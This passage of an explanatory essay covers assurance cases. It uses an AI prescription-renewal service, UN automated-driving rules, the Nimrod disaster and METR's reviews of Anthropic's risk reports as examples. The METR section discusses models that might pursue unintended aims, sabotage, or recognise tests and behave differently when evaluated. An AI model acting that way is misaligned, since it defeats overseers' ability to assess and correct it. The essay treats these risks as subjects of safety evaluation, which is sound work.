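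The six subclaims also depend on each other. Recovery relies on monitoring, and the per-action checks rely on escalation, because blocking a renewal that fails a check is harmless only if somebody then deals with the patient. If the company withdraws the escalation claim because physicians are overwhelmed, it cannot respond by referring every renewal to them. It might instead stop accepting new patients and let those who are waiting have a week's supply of the lower-risk drugs.

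### The claim that nothing is missing

Even if all six subclaims are true, the top claim does not follow. Suppose renewals become so convenient that patients stop seeing a doctor. Every renewal may be appropriate, yet nobody notices a patient's early kidney disease or growing depression. None of the six subclaims covers this harm, because each concerns the renewal and not the doctor's visits that patients miss.

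A deductive case therefore needs a seventh claim, that the other six leave no important route to harm. Hawkins and colleagues require a separate argument that the engineers' list of hazardous scenarios is complete and correct. Completeness is much harder to establish than a waiting time. The company can ask pharmacists, patients and the physicians who opposed the pilot what it has overlooked. It can also compare how often its patients see a doctor with how often similar patients do. If its patients' visits fall sharply, it should withdraw the seventh claim even if no renewal has gone wrong.

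Some evidence belongs to other organisations, such as the operator of the prescription database. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that suppliers write cases for their own components and that manufacturers build on them. The database operator could support a claim that 99% of new prescriptions appear within a day. Doctronic would then have to show that the remaining 1% does not make its service dangerous. If the operator withdraws its claim, Doctronic's boundary claim loses its support.

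### The UN rules of June 2026

Safety cases are about to become part of vehicle approval in much of the world. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Countries approved identical sets of rules in two votes because two treaties with different members govern vehicle standards, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

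Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls. The rules will join this agreement as UN Regulation No. 185. The formal notice of 30 July gives members six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of members, meaning at least 13 of the 62, object. Those that voted in June were unanimous. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to the 1998 agreement, which does not oblige members to recognise each other's approvals.

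Three requirements carry most of the weight:

| Requirement | What the manufacturer must do | Equivalent for prescription renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage safety from development until after release, under audit | Name who owns the drug list, who investigates harm and who can stop the service |
| Safety case | Present claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk | The worked case above |
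| In-service monitoring and reporting | Track performance on the road continuously and report serious occurrences to the authorities | Count hospital admissions and report dangerous renewals to the state |

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that the car must drive at least as well as a competent human and store safety-relevant data. Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's commentary, notes that none of these is sufficient alone. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments are credible. A simulator that never produces construction closures would be poor evidence of how the car handles them, however many miles it drives there.

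GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained in March that the rules rely more on these three requirements than on strict tests with a pass mark. This is sensible, since developers can tune a car to pass a fixed test, and no fixed test covers every street. But it makes the approving authority's job harder, because someone there must be able to find the weak step in an argument that the manufacturer has spent years preparing. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), written about the draft, says that authorities may demand audits, demonstrations or additional tests. If one authority accepts weak arguments, its approval still opens the other markets under the 1958 agreement. The forum has been preparing guidance on how to structure a safety case and provide evidence, which could reduce differences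 between authorities.

### Written to confirm safety: the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer appointed by the British government to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

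Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to document this belief. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and the customer accepted the work as finished.

Anyone who writes a case to obtain approval has a reason to look for supporting evidence and stop once there is enough. The team running a renewal service could make this mistake by treating several months without a serious incident as proof that renewals are safe, then writing the case around it.

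Bloomfield and Rushby address this by making the search for defeaters part of their method. A company could assign a separate team to find them, and could record whether each one is refuted, resolved by a change or still open. It would refuse to approve the case while a serious defeater remained open. Under that rule, nobody could have accepted the Nimrod case with so many hazards unresolved.

The logic is convincing, but *Assurance 2.0* is a manifesto and does not measure how many accidents the method would prevent. People also find only the defeaters they can imagine. Software can check a case for contradictions, but it cannot detect that a database is late unless somebody has described the database. A company could at least check its reviewers by planting flaws in a case, such as a test result from the wrong version of the AI.

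### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Independent reviewers have less reason to confirm what the company hopes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, resembles an assurance case. One part uses eight numbered claims to argue that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. One claim, much like the seventh in the renewal case, is that Anthropic has considered the relevant threats sufficiently. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

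METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the training meant to align them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

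So the reviewers accepted the top claim and replaced much of the argument beneath it. This matters because an argument based on good safeguards might still hold for a more capable model, whereas one based on limited capability fails once the next model no longer has those limits. The renewal pilot's good record has a similar limit, because it comes from a phase in which physicians checked every order.

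METR has reached similar verdicts before. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found several subclaims weak. It said it was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

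These reviews are good evidence that outsiders find weaknesses a company's own process leaves in place. How much they find probably depends on what they can see. The October review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. In November, METR reviewed a different section with much wider access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

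An independent reviewer can also fail. Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ, the independent reviewer of the Nimrod safety case, for approving work it had not properly checked. A company that commissions a review should therefore let the reviewer see the raw data and publish objections without its permission, and pay the same fee whatever the verdict.

### What does "very unlikely" mean?

Assurance cases often express confidence in words that nobody can check. Anthropic's report claims that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". It supports this with four arguments, two concluding that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can together justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they do not share a weakness.

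Suppose that the odds of a hidden fault start at 1 to 1 and that each of four lines of support divides those odds by three. If the four lines are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If they all fail together whenever a model detects that it is being tested, they count as one line, and the odds fall only to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. A reader who sees only the words cannot tell which calculation the company had in mind.

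In the renewal case, doubt accumulates instead, because the top claim needs all seven supporting claims. If the company is 95% confident in each, its confidence in all seven together could be as low as

1 − 7 × 0.05 = 65%

To be 95% confident in the whole, it would need about 99.3% confidence in each claim, unless it can show that the doubts overlap.

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) proposes stating a measurable quantity and its uncertainty, as the reliability claim does with its 1 in 1,000. It also helps to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false:

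strength of evidence = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose physicians read only the AI's interviews for a set of renewals and find nothing wrong. The chance of this result might be 95% if the AI asks all the right questions and 85% if it omits one. The ratio is about 1.1, so the result is only weak evidence that the AI asks all the right questions. If the chance of finding nothing wrong in hospital records were also 95% when the AI asks all the right questions, but only 19% when it omits one, the ratio would be 5, and a clean result would be much stronger evidence.

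Numbers work well for waiting times and error rates, where the company has data. A probability for the claim that nothing is missing would mostly be a guess. Where a company has no data, listing the open doubts is more honest than writing "97%". *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* also argues that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case.

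### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case describes a system as it was when the case was written. If Doctronic added a drug, changed the AI's threshold or lost a data feed the following week, the document would look as convincing as before.

In a *dynamic assurance case*, live data feed into the claims. Suppose the prescription database falls two days behind on a Monday. The renewal case would then change as follows:

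1. The delay exceeds the one-day limit, so the boundary claim loses its support.
2. The top claim depends on the boundary claim, so the company suspends the grant.
3. Renewals go to physicians before release.
4. Once the database has caught up, staff compare the renewals from the period of the delay with the new records.
5. The owner of the grant restores it if they find no outdated dose, and otherwise has the cause repaired first.

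Software can carry out the first three steps within seconds. A person should take the last one, because something may have gone wrong in the meantime even if the data feed is working.

The UN rules support this approach by requiring monitoring after release, but Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, so there is no record of how well it works. Whatever the software, live data can update only the claims that someone has connected to a measurement, and a few weeks without incidents are little evidence about rare disasters. In March, METR reasonably used Claude's public record as one of several supports, but the record would have been weak on its own.

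Updating the whole case after every change would take a lot of work, and staff would soon start copying old answers. The company can reduce the work by recording what each piece of evidence depends on, as the insurer did with the facts behind an approval, and then reviewing only the claims that a change affects. A new AI model still affects most of them. If a new model arrives every two months and the reviews take three months, the case will always be out of date, and the company has to update the model less often or leave the physicians in place.
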